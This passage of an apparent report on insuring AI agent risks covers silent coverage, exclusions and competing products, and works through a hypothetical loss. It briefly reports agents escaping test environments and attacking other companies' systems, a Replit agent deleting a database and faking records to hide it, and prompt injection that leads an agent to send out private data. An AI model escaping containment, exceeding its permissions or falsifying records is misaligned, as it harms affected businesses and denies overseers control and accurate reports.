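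Lloyd's required insurers to either exclude cyber losses or cover them explicitly. Trout and colleagues want regulators and Lloyd's to do the same for AI by setting a date for the end of silent coverage. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are already adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while US insurers remain focused on exclusions.

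Supporters of exclusion can point to cyber insurance, a market that PYMNTS describes as maturing after insurers removed cyber losses from standard policies and sold separate cover. However, insurers had been developing specialist cyber policies since the 1990s, and businesses could already buy them before Lloyd's acted. AI-specific policies are much newer, and their limits currently reach about $50 million, less than 4% of a loss as large as Merck's.

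### Whether insurers can return to a risk they exclude

Trout and colleagues mainly object that an exclusion is "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". An insurer that rejects every AI claim has little reason to investigate what went wrong or what it cost, so it will lack the claims experience to set a price when it later wants to sell AI cover. In the meantime, its customers bear the losses. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, has also criticised broad exclusions, saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asking for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

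Insurers lose less experience by excluding AI losses than it first appears, because they learn little from silent coverage either. Trout and colleagues themselves point out that silent AI claims are scattered across cyber, liability and other policies, so no one team sees them all. An insurer may pay for an agent's mistake and record it as an ordinary software failure. Under an exclusion, someone at least has to ask whether AI caused a loss, even if the insurer then refuses to pay for it.

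Supporters of exclusions answer that customers can pay extra to restore the excluded cover, an arrangement known as a buy-back. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which sells such cover, predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand". National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* says the exclusions have prompted insurers to introduce AI-specific products, and suggests that these may soon become the norm.

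Suppose an insurer excludes AI losses for 1,000 customers, and 200 of them buy back $250,000 of cover for $3,000 each. The insurer collects $600,000, enough to pay two claims in full. It learns which customers consider themselves exposed, and it can study every failure they report. But it learns nothing about the other 800, and the 200 may be unusually risky, which is adverse selection again. If those 200 buy from a specialist instead, the original insurer learns nothing about them either.

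Customers also have to notice that they have lost cover before they can buy it back. Many firms in Jia and colleagues' survey thought they were already covered, and some of them would be wrong if their insurer added an exclusion at renewal. Kenneally said in November 2026 that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies.

Insuraviews's presenters expect insurers to start offering a middle course, as they did with cyber. They predict that, alongside blanket exclusions, some insurers will exclude AI losses but restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and can open to an audit. Such terms would give businesses a reason to tell their insurers which agents they run, which underwriters at Lloyd's mostly don't know.

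## The case that the warnings are overblown

The *Financial Times* covered the AIUC report on 14 July 2026 and reported the objection that the warnings are overblown and help to sell new AI insurance. PYMNTS attributes this view to unnamed industry figures, and Rosanes doesn't name them either.

No named person or company seems to have made the whole accusation, but several have defended parts of it. Gibson comes closest, arguing in the newsletter article *Stop calling everything AI risk* that AI is a tool and not a kind of loss. Gibson calls broad "AI coverage" labels misleading, though possibly useful for marketing. However, Gibson doesn't mention AIUC or accuse anyone of exaggerating the danger.

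Serene Davis, the global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, similarly said that QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Four of Davis's colleagues at QBE co-wrote the AIUC report. In *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for brokers, Chubb also denies that AI creates a new category of insured risk, but it expects AI to make losses more severe and to make it harder to tell which policy pays.

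### Familiar harms from a new tool

Gibson compares AI to a hammer. A builder can drop a hammer on a passer-by and a burglar can break a window with one, and insurers cover the injury or the theft rather than selling hammer insurance. Similarly, an AI agent can leak private data, give bad advice or defame a competitor, and insurers already sell policies for each of those harms.

This argument makes the 90% figure look less alarming. Business policies don't usually mention spreadsheets either. Suppose a tax adviser misses a deadline and costs a client $80,000. The client loses the same amount whether the adviser forgot the date, copied it from a faulty spreadsheet or relied on an agent that misread it, and a professional indemnity policy that doesn't mention AI would ordinarily pay in all three cases. If agents miss deadlines about as often as people do, the insurer has charged roughly the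 right price without knowing that the adviser uses an agent.

WTW's *Insuring the AI age* (2025) also predicts that most organisations will address AI risks through the insurance they already buy. Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in London, told Insurance Times that common definitions of a computer system in cyber policies are certain to include generative AI. But he gave this as an example of silent AI risk, because the policies include AI whether or not the insurer intended it.

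The hammer comparison is weaker on price. Gibson accepts that AI can make losses more frequent, and can make them larger by repeating one error thousands or millions of times. Suppose an accountant misunderstands a new tax rule and files 12 returns wrongly before a colleague notices. At $2,000 a client, the mistake costs $24,000. If an agent makes the same error on 900 returns overnight, it costs $1.8 million. The same policy would cover the same kind of harm in both cases, but a premium based on the accountant's mistakes would be far too low for the agent's. Existing policies may therefore be suitable for covering AI losses even if their current prices are wrong.

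Gibson's argument also counts against broad AI exclusions, which could remove cover for ordinary negligence. Gibson would rather insurers ask what a customer's AI does, how autonomous it is and what happens when it is wrong. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask much the same questions.

### Repricing at each renewal

Most business policies last a year, so an insurer that has charged too little can correct its price at the next renewal. The earlier insurer with 1,000 technology firms makes $1.5 million on $12 million of premiums. If agents cause two extra losses of $700,000 each in the first year, its profit falls to $100,000. Raising premiums by 12% would cover the increase. If agents caused two more losses each year and the insurer raised premiums by the same amount each time, its prices would always be a year behind its losses, but it would never lose money.

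Insurers can also change what a policy covers, and some have done so without waiting for a disaster. Assured (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that QBE and Beazley were introducing sub-limits in cyber policies for some AI losses, such as unauthorised use of a customer's AI systems. In June, the specialist insurer CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording for seven of its main policies. These changes suggest the industry can adapt, but they also move insurers away from silent coverage, as the AIUC report recommends.

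Repricing works only if claims arrive soon enough to affect the next price. Many liability policies for cyber and professional mistakes are "claims-made", which means they pay for claims that customers bring during the policy year. General liability policies are usually "occurrence-based" (Zhu 2026, *Insurance of Agentic AI*), which means they cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the lawsuit comes much later.

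Suppose agents that control warehouse machinery begin injuring people in 2026, causing $1.4 million of losses a year, but the first lawsuits arrive in 2029. By then the insurer has sold three years of cover at the old price and owes $4.2 million for them. It can raise its price in 2029 but can't collect more for the earlier years.

Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) describes this delay as a current problem. Claims data on AI has barely surfaced in liability insurance, where losses take years to emerge. Prices in that market are also falling and terms are loosening, which makes insurers reluctant to restrict cover. If one insurer alone raised its premiums by 12%, it might lose customers. Trout and colleagues go further and argue that insurers need to learn from claims much faster than once a year, because agents change so quickly.

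### The lack of reported losses

Skeptics can also point to how little insurers have had to pay. Neither Claims Journal nor Insurance Insider names a large insurer that has reported a serious loss from an AI agent. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, but Claims Journal wrote in August that those incidents caused no reported damage.

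By October, some insurers were more worried. Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, reported that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over agents that escape their developers' control. The preparations were prompted by incidents that included an attack by an OpenAI agent on the startup Hugging Face. Insurers and their lawyers were studying whether policies would cover such claims, including directors and officers policies if someone sued the heads of AI companies. The story doesn't report that any insurer has paid such a claim.

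Rosanes cites a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. This result doesn't establish how large the losses were or whether agents caused them.

The lack of reported losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because insurers may record agents' mistakes as ordinary negligence. Suppose an insurer averages 40 negligence claims a year and agents add six. Random variation alone would move the total by more than six in about three years out of ten, so the insurer could be paying for agents' mistakes without knowing it and report no AI losses. Zhu therefore wants insurers to record from the start what part AI played in each claim.

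### Insurability and the division of losses

Zhu, an engineer at New York University, argues that the market's central challenge is now how to divide responsibility when AI behaviour, a cyber attack and a faulty service all contribute to one loss, rather than whether insurers can cover agents. This supports part of the case against the warnings, because it treats agent losses as a problem that existing kinds of insurance can mostly handle.

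Zhu ranks AI systems by autonomy. The lowest are chatbots that only give advice, followed by tools that prepare actions for a person to approve, agents that act alone, groups of agents that share work, and agents that control physical equipment. An insurer should base its price on what the customer has authorised the system to do, because the same model could be a small risk when it drafts documents for a person to review and a much larger one when it can make payments.

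The insurer would first identify the primary cause of the loss to decide which policy pays. For most causes, such as a security breach or an injury, an existing kind of policy would pay. If a model fell below a promised level of accuracy, a performance warranty could pay a set amount. Losses with mixed causes would need rules that the insurers had agreed on in advance, and a separate limit for AI losses.

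Insurers can agree in advance how to share a loss that might fall under more than one policy. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and a company's payment agent follows them and transfers $3 million. The company has a cyber policy with a $5 million limit and a separate AI liability policy. The cyber insurer blames the agent's error, while the AI insurer blames the attack. If they had agreed to split such losses 60:40, the cyber insurer would pay $1.8 million and the AI insurer $1.2 million. The company would be paid without waiting for the insurers to settle the dispute, and would still have $3.2 million of cyber cover for the rest of the year. The insurer Chaucer and the AI insurance specialist Armilla already sell a combined product, Vanguard AI, with agreed rules of this kind.

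However, an insurer that doesn't know its share of the losses can't set the right price, even if it can predict the total perfectly. If a customer's agents are expected to cause $10,000 of losses a year, an insurer that bears all of them needs to charge at least $10,000, while one that bears 40% needs to charge at least $4,000. Zhu doesn't think the current arrangement is good enough, and wants insurers to replace silent coverage with explicit wording wherever feasible.

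Zhu may also be too quick to treat insurability as settled. The consultant Joerg Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that insurers spent the summer debating whether they could insure AI liability, and that most had decided they couldn't for now. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording rather than adding exclusions. Insurability seems to depend on the kind of policy. Zhu relies largely on public descriptions of insurance products and acknowledges that no mature data on agent losses exist.

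### AIUC's interest in the warning

AIUC certifies agents against its own standard and also insures them, so it would benefit if insurers and businesses accepted its argument. Goldman reports that Nat Friedman's investment firm led AIUC's $15 million funding round in 2025. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, was Anthropic's first product and sales hire, and Rajiv Dattani, another co-founder, previously helped run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

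Kvist predicted in July 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, about 18 times the $28 billion that the reinsurer Munich Re expects the whole cyber insurance market to reach by then. Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC forecasts only $1 billion in premiums for standalone AI insurance by 2029. The two forecasts may count different things, but AIUC's investors have more to gain if Kvist is closer to being right. Even so, Pieroni told Insurance Insider that silent AI would be "much more profound than silent cyber", because insurers could separate cyber losses from other cover more easily.

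Proeve identifies a more specific conflict, which is that an evaluation is no longer independent when the company that evaluates an agent also insures it. A lenient test would let AIUC certify and insure more agents. Trout and colleagues argue that paying for failures gives an insurer a reason to test carefully, but AIUC sells its policies on behalf of Beazley, so Beazley may bear much of the losses from a lenient test. AIUC's own incentive to test carefully would then depend on whether it earns less when claims are high. Proeve, who wants an independent body to supply evidence about agents, also has an interest as the founder of a firm that advises and audits insurers.

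Other authors of the report work for companies that could profit from its recommendations:

- QBE and Generali could sell the explicit cover.
- Aon and Tysers, as brokers, could earn money arranging it. Aon launched a service that assesses companies' AI risks on 28 July, two weeks after the *Financial Times* story, according to Musselwhite (2026), in *Aon launches AI Risk Diagnostic to help organisations manage AI risks*.
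- Moody's Analytics models risk for insurers, and the report recommends that risk modellers develop AI catastrophe scenarios and help insurers with pricing.

Dattani, who also co-wrote the report, answered the objection in the *Financial Times* by arguing that legal liability had held back wider use of AI at larger companies. "Businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed," Dattani said. This is a reason for businesses to want insurance, but it doesn't address whether AIUC has exaggerated the risk. The claim is also too strong, since many businesses already use AI without AI-specific cover.

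AIUC has a commercial motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't make its claims false. Insurers that sell conventional policies also have an interest in persuading customers that those policies are enough. Each claim needs checking, especially those that rest on AIUC's own judgement. The $200 billion estimate depends heavily on scores that AIUC chose, so it deserves more suspicion than the warning about silent coverage, which Allianz Commercial has also given.

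### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most direct test would compare businesses that use agents with similar businesses that do the same work without them. If their claims cost about the same, silent coverage would be a much smaller pricing problem than Trout and colleagues believe. One insurer might not have enough customers to detect a difference. If 1% of firms without agents and 1.5% of firms with them made a claim, 1,000 firms in each group would produce about 10 and 15 claims, a difference that could be due to chance. With 10,000 firms in each group, the totals would be about 100 and 150, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

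Insurers could test whether repricing at each annual renewal is fast enough by tracking the estimated cost of claims on the liability policies they sold in 2026. If the estimate hardly changes between 2027 and 2030, it probably is. If the estimate keeps rising as late lawsuits arrive, insurers will have sold several years of cover too cheaply. A single failure that hit many customers at once would be even stronger evidence against the view that the warnings are overblown, because all the losses would arrive before any insurer could change its prices.

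If Gibson is right, insurers should usually be able to identify the harm behind a claim under silent policies and pay under the matching policy. Frequent refusals, or long disputes between insurers over who owes what, would support the report's case for explicit wording even if total losses stayed small.

The accusation that AIUC is mainly selling a product has to be tested differently, by comparing losses from agents that passed AIUC-1 with losses from similar agents that never took it. If the certified agents cause fewer or smaller losses, the certificate is useful to customers. Otherwise it is worth little, although the risk in insurers' existing policies could still be real.

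## Which policies would pay for an AI agent's mistake today

How serious the problem is depends partly on how much of insurers' exposure comes from "silent" policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks, and on whether and how much those policies would pay on a claim.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues credit the 90% figure to the *AI Fact Sheet 2026* from the insurance broker Aon. Three Aon employees, Kevin Kalinich, Jesus Gonzalez and Vitaly Baranov, co-wrote the AIUC report, so the figure is not independent of the report. Kalinich and Gonzalez were also the contacts for the previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in 2025* (2025), which was for law firms, accountants and consultants. According to its disclaimer, the commentary is "based solely on Aon's experience as insurance practitioners".

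The 90% figure is therefore probably an informed judgement rather than a measurement. Trout and colleagues don't explain what Aon counted. They also present the figure "as of March 2026" but record that they consulted the fact sheet on 31 December 2025. Aon's *AI Risk 2026*, an overview for business leaders, discusses silent cover but gives no percentage.

This exposure would also be hard to measure. Trout and colleagues quote a warning that many insurers' portfolio managers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", because they don't ask customers about AI and have no data. Aon could hardly have added up exposures that insurers haven't recorded. As a broker, it can check whether the policies it arranges mention AI, but it would still have to estimate how much agents' mistakes might cost under each policy.

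The share of an insurer's AI exposure that is silent, meaning it comes from policies that don't mention AI, also depends on how exposure is measured. A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 ordinary technology policies that don't mention AI, each with a $2 million limit, and 20 AI policies with $10 million limits. Its exposure is 98% silent by number of policies and 91% silent by total limits. But if the insurer expects $500 of AI losses a year from each ordinary policy and $50,000 from each AI policy, because customers who buy AI cover run riskier agents, the silent share of expected losses is 33%.

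Trout and colleagues have stronger support for their claim that the "vast majority" of agent risk is silent. They cite Insurance Insider and the reinsurer Swiss Re as well as Aon, and RAND's study of policy filings also suggests this. Overall, the evidence supports "most" much better than "over 90%".

### What a silent policy leaves open

An insurer usually checks a claim in stages. It asks whether the policy covers that kind of loss, whether an exclusion removes the cover, and whether the customer met conditions such as reporting the loss promptly. Then it applies the policy's limit. If a policy never mentions AI, its other terms decide whether it covers an agent's mistake. The claim can pass every stage or fail at any of them for reasons unrelated to AI.

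If Gibson is right that AI mostly causes familiar harms, policies that don't mention AI should pay many claims. The law firm Jones Day, in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), similarly advises policyholders that their existing policies may cover many AI exposures. Courts in many places also interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

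AI makes it harder to decide what kind of loss has occurred. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares silent AI cover with silent cyber cover. With cyber, the question is usually whether a cyber event caused a loss claimed under another policy. With AI, the two sides may disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was the tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was only part of the background. If a travel company's AI agent books 300 people onto a cancelled ferry, the company could blame its own poor service, faulty software or the ferry operator's out-of-date timetable. Each explanation could place the loss under a different policy.

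A policy can also limit coverage for AI losses without naming AI. Kalinich told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that some errors and omissions policies exclude claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithmic systems (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*). A customer who searched such a policy for "artificial intelligence" might find nothing and conclude that it didn't address AI. Aon also warns that some endorsements look like clarifications but reduce existing coverage.

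### A map of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues tried to establish which AI threats the insurance market covered as of May 2026. They took 55 threats from published catalogues of AI security risks, such as invented facts, poisoned training data and hijacked agents. They compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products and endorsements, six existing kinds of policy, and six sets of exclusions. This gave 1,430 combinations.

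Three people coded each combination independently, using language models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements as a group and used the more cautious code when they couldn't agree.

| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: the product publicly claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
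| Silent: neither clearly covered nor excluded | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% is compatible with the claim that nearly all exposure is silent, because Leung and colleagues counted combinations of threats and products without considering how many businesses buy each product. Standard cyber insurance, which many businesses hold, counts as much as a startup's new AI policy. More than half of the 26 items are products that exist to cover AI, and these could account for most of the affirmative combinations while insuring only a small share of the agents in use.

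The study also uses a generous standard for affirmative coverage. It relies on public documents, mostly insurers' own descriptions, so a product counts as covering invented facts if its web page names them, even though the contract may be narrower. Leung and colleagues therefore call their affirmative figures an upper bound. They also read the Insurance Services Office exclusions narrowly, as removing coverage for only three of the 55 threats, although they expect insurers to apply the exclusions more widely.

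A few products account for much of the result. Of the 243 affirmative codes, AIUC's policy has 44, the cyber insurer Coalition's AI endorsement has 41, and the AI specialist Armilla's liability policy has 30, which is nearly half in total. W. R. Berkley's absolute exclusion and a group of exclusions for architects, engineers and other design professionals account for 72 of the 91 excluded combinations.

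Of the 55 threats, 28 are about agents, the tools they connect to, or the add-on "skills" that extend what they can do. A product with wording as broad as "AI agent failure" could count as covering any threat that phrase plausibly includes, which partly explains AIUC's high score. The Lloyd's insurer Apollo, whose product concentrates on autonomous systems, has 16 affirmative codes. No product had wording updated specifically for the ten threats from skills.

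No product in the study expressly covers or excludes one of the most dangerous ways to set up an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent set up this way can read private data, receives content from strangers, and can send information out, so an attacker can use prompt injection to make it send out the private data. Leung and colleagues think businesses should first remove one of the three abilities, and that insurers should ask about them before offering cover.

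Products also don't concentrate on the threats that occur most often. A companion study by Leung and colleagues, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records may miss drift because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news.

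### A $2 million payment to a fraudster

A hypothetical loss shows how existing policies would respond. A medical supplies distributor uses an agent to order stock and pay suppliers. A software developer built the agent on another company's foundation model. A criminal posing as a regular supplier sends the agent new bank details and asks for delivery records to "reconcile the account". The agent pays the criminal $2 million and sends the records of 30,000 customers.

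The distributor spends $400,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers, and owes customers $600,000 in compensation. Its total loss is $3 million. It has these policies, none of which mentions AI:

- cyber insurance with a $3 million limit, and a $250,000 sub-limit for payments made because of fraud;
- crime insurance with a $1 million limit for computer fraud, and a $250,000 sub-limit for payments by employees who were deceived;
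- general liability insurance;
- directors and officers insurance.

The developer has a technology errors and omissions policy with a $5 million limit, but its contract with the distributor caps its liability at $150,000.

**Cyber insurance** is the policy most likely to cover the costs of the exposed records. Zhu finds that it usually pays only if there has been a security breach, a privacy failure or something similar. Sending 30,000 customers' records to a criminal looks like a privacy failure, so the insurer would probably owe the $1 million for investigation, letters and compensation.

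The insurer could object that nobody broke in, because the agent had permission to open the records and sent them itself. Some cyber claims depend on whether there was "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and Leung and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether manipulating a language model counts. The form of the message may matter, since hidden instructions that take control of the agent resemble hacking, while a plausible lie about bank details resembles ordinary fraud. Even if the insurer accepts that the $2 million payment was cyber crime, it would owe only the $250,000 sub-limit.

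**Crime insurance** covers theft, forgery and fraud, so it is the natural policy for claiming the $2 million. Its computer fraud cover usually applies when a criminal uses a computer to take money without permission. Social engineering cover, which insures against deception, usually applies when an employee believes a false instruction and sends the money. Neither fits this loss well, because the criminal never controlled the distributor's bank account and no employee believed the message.

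The insurer could therefore refuse the claim, or accept it as deception and pay only $250,000. It might also cite a condition that someone must telephone the supplier before paying a new account, which the agent didn't do. The distributor would reply that it had put the agent in an employee's place, and that the policy doesn't exclude software. Rosanes describes a similar argument that could follow the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals used deepfake video calls to persuade an employee to transfer about $25 million. The insurer and policyholder would probably dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

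The developer has **technology errors and omissions insurance**. The distributor would have little reason to buy it because it doesn't sell technology. To collect from the developer's insurer, the distributor would have to show that the agent was faulty and that the developer is legally responsible. Zhu finds that these policies broadly cover faulty software, but may be ambiguous about invented facts or drift if they don't mention them. The insurer could argue that the agent did what the distributor had authorised it to do. Even if that argument failed, the insurer would owe no more than the developer does, which is $150,000.

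**General liability insurance** would probably pay nothing. Nobody was injured, and insurers generally argue that lost money and data are not damaged property. The advertising injury part of some policies covers a "publication" that violates someone's privacy, and the distributor might argue that sending out its customers' private records was one. But many insurers have added exclusions for data breaches, and an AI exclusion could also apply.

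**Directors and officers insurance** wouldn't replace the $2 million either, although it might pay if investors sued the directors for letting an agent make large payments without approval. Aon lists a lack of human oversight among the main AI risks for boards. The insurer might argue that the suit is about a privacy breach, which some of these policies exclude. If the distributor is a family business, it may have no outside investors who could sue.

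The table shows three possible results if nobody sues the directors. The results exclude deductibles, the amount a customer pays toward a loss before the insurer pays anything.

| Policy | Favourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: exposed records | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Cyber: fraudulent payment | $250,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Crime | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Developer's errors and omissions | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
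| General liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Directors and officers | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total paid | $2,400,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| Left with the distributor | $600,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |

All three results come from the same policies and the same facts. The distributor would recover most of its loss if each insurer read its policy generously, and nothing if each read it strictly. The mixed result seems most realistic, because the exposed records fit the cyber policy much better than the payment fits the crime policy.

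Even in the favourable case, where the cyber and crime policies both cover part of the payment, the claim could take time to settle. Each policy may have an "other insurance" clause that makes it pay only after any other policy that applies. If both do, each insurer could wait for the other to pay first. Aon says one advantage of adding AI cover to an existing policy, instead of buying a separate one, is that it avoids such disputes.

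### How the insurers would blame each other

Through subrogation, an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. If the distributor's cyber insurer paid $1.25 million, it could pursue the developer. It would argue that an agent designed to pay suppliers should verify new bank details and never send customer records to strangers.

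The developer's insurer would answer that the distributor gave the agent too much access or set it up badly. It might show that the distributor had turned off a setting that required human approval for new accounts. Zhu expects claims against developers to focus on defective design and poor performance, and claims against users to focus on how they deployed and supervised the system. A single loss could involve both kinds of fault.

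The contract between the two companies may matter more than either argument. With the $150,000 cap, the distributor's insurer can recover at most that amount, because it has no greater rights than its customer. If the contract had no cap and a court put 60% of the blame on the developer, the developer would owe $1.8 million of the $3 million loss.

A company whose AI agent makes a mistake is unlikely to recover much from the foundation model's provider. Leung and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to compensate customers for some claims, mainly about intellectual property and what their models produce. They describe these promises as narrow, because the providers won't accept unlimited liability for everything other companies build on their models.

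Kalinich asks who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake: the software developer, the business that enabled the agent, or the person who set its instructions. Without good records, the insurers may be unable to tell. Zhu recommends that policies require customers to keep logs, approval records and a history of the model versions they used. In the distributor's case, the insurers could use these records to check whether the agent received a warning about the new account and whether anyone had changed the agent's permissions.

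Deceptive agents raise a further problem because policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but insurers wrote those exclusions with people in mind. If an agent deletes a database and then fakes records to hide it, as Replit's did, nobody at the company intended the harm. Trout and colleagues conclude that traditional policies don't adequately address whether such behaviour triggers exclusions.

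Some insurers reduce these disputes by combining several kinds of cover in one policy. According to Zhu, Chubb and Beazley sell technology firms policies that cover professional mistakes, media claims and cyber incidents together. A developer with such a policy has fewer insurers to argue with, although it could still dispute which section and sub-limit apply. The policy also does not settle a dispute with the distributor's insurers.

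### Policies that name AI

Insurers now sell several products that explicitly cover AI losses, but the products differ considerably in which losses they cover. The table, based on Leung and colleagues and on Zhu, shows what was publicly known about some of these products by mid-2026.

| Seller | What the cover is for | Limit, condition or launch |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Liability for agents' invented facts, data leaks and intellectual property infringement | Up to $50 million; tied to an AIUC-1 audit |
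| Armilla | Liability for damage from errors, invented facts and poor performance | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model's failure to meet an agreed level of performance | Limits set for each guarantee; sold since 2018 |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Added to a cyber policy; introduced in October 2024 |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Added to a cyber policy; announced in December 2025 |
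| HSB, part of Munich Re | Lawsuits against small businesses over their use of AI | Sold through other insurers since March 2026 |
| Vouch | Bias, intellectual property claims and invented facts | Added to errors and omissions cover, mainly for startups |
| Testudo | AI liability for medium-sized businesses | Began selling in January 2026 |

CFC, by contrast, includes its AI wording in policies it already sells. A customer may then get clearer cover but no separate AI limit. This can help if the existing limit is large enough, but that limit may have to cover both AI mistakes and all the year's other claims.

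Much of this cover wouldn't replace the distributor's $2 million. Armilla's and HSB's policies cover liability, so they would pay for harm to others but not for money the distributor sent to a criminal. AIUC's policy lists data leaks, so it might pay the distributor's customers, or the distributor itself if the agent's developer bought the policy and was at fault. AXA XL's endorsement suits companies that develop their own models, but the distributor uses someone else's agent. Coalition's endorsement pays to deal with a deepfake, but Leung and colleagues note that recovering a payment to a fraudster would depend on the wording of the crime or social engineering cover.

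Munich Re's product works more like a guarantee than an ordinary liability policy. A developer promises its customers that a system will perform at a certain level, and Munich Re backs the promise. For example, the developer might promise that its agent will handle 99% of invoices correctly, with a $100,000 refund if it falls short. If the agent handled only 97% of 10,000 invoices correctly, the guarantee would pay. If its only mistake was the $2 million payment, it would have handled 99.99% correctly and the guarantee would pay nothing. The product therefore suits frequent small errors, which are easy to count, much better than one expensive error.

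A buyer can learn very little about how readily the insurers pay. Leung and colleagues found that no figures had been published for any of the AI products showing how claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two years, so they had little experience to report. Munich Re has a longer record but doesn't publish losses for its AI product.

Prices are also hard to compare. Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. Munich Re charges according to how much the customer uses the system. Kalinich told the Senate that insurers usually charge extra for AI endorsements and base the amount partly on whether a customer can document controls such as audit trails and tests for bias. Two businesses with the same agent could therefore pay different prices for the same coverage limit.

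Aon would earn commissions on standalone AI policies, but it expects businesses to adopt them slowly because they are narrow and insurers offer limited amounts of cover. Aon says insurers are clarifying the wording of existing policies and making selective changes, and it sees no general retreat from AI risk in those policies. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re thinks AI liability products may develop alongside cyber insurance at first and eventually merge with it into broader cover for digital risks.

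Gallagher Re is less confident about businesses' current protection. In March 2026 it reported that standard policies offer only fragmented cover for AI liability, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo, which sells AI cover, helped produce the report, but the description fits the distributor's case, where two policies would each cover part of a payment that neither was designed for.

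### The gap for a small firm and a large one

The largest AI policy limits on sale are already more than enough for a small firm. The distributor lost $3 million, but even a $50 million policy wouldn't help if it didn't cover payments to fraudsters. In the mixed result, half of the loss is uninsured because of the crime policy's wording and two $250,000 sub-limits. If the crime insurer agreed in writing to treat the agent like an employee and raised the sub-limit for deception to $1 million, the uninsured part would fall from $1.5 million to $750,000.

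Jones Day advises policyholders to negotiate clear definitions of "AI", "generative AI" and "use", but a small firm that buys a standard policy through a local broker often has to accept the insurer's wording. It may do better to restrict what the agent can do. Requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account would probably have prevented the $2 million loss, and keeping customer records away from the purchasing agent would have prevented the other $1 million.

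A large company can negotiate its policy wording, but it can't buy enough explicit AI cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that current AI limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need, which implies that those deployments will need limits of roughly $500 million to $5 billion. Kalinich made the same complaint about cover for larger clients a year earlier.

If a payroll company's agent filed the wrong taxes for 40,000 employers, costing each of them $10,000, the company would owe $400 million. A $50 million AI policy would cover 12.5% of that, and the company would have to claim the rest on its professional indemnity policies. If it had $300 million of that cover, in three $100 million layers from different insurers, and the middle insurer had excluded AI, the other two could pay $200 million. The company would have to pay at least $150 million itself. The top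 insurer might also refuse to pay until someone had paid the middle layer's $100 million.

Fenwick suggests that businesses consider filling such gaps with a captive, an insurer that the business owns, or with a policy designed to pay where others don't. A captive can cover an agent on whatever terms its owner chooses, but the owner supplies its capital and so would still bear much of a $150 million loss. Reinsuring the captive would reduce that amount, if the owner could find a reinsurer willing to cover the agent.

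## Whether losses from AI are becoming more frequent or larger

Trout and colleagues think that AI now causes fewer incidents per unit of use than it did in 2023, but that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. They support the claim about frequency with an index that AIUC built from public data, and the claim about cost mainly with a handful of lawsuits.

### The incident index and the usage index

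AIUC wanted a figure for AI like the number of road deaths per mile driven, which can fall even while total deaths rise. Nobody counts all AI failures, so it combined four series that each capture some of them from 2023 to 2025:

- reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press stories, about generative AI or the most advanced models;
- OpenAI's figures for notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, moderation actions it took on its own initiative, and reports it made to a US centre for missing and exploited children;
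- Anthropic's figures for accounts it banned and reports it made to the same centre;
- lawsuits over generative AI or the most advanced models, from a George Washington University database.

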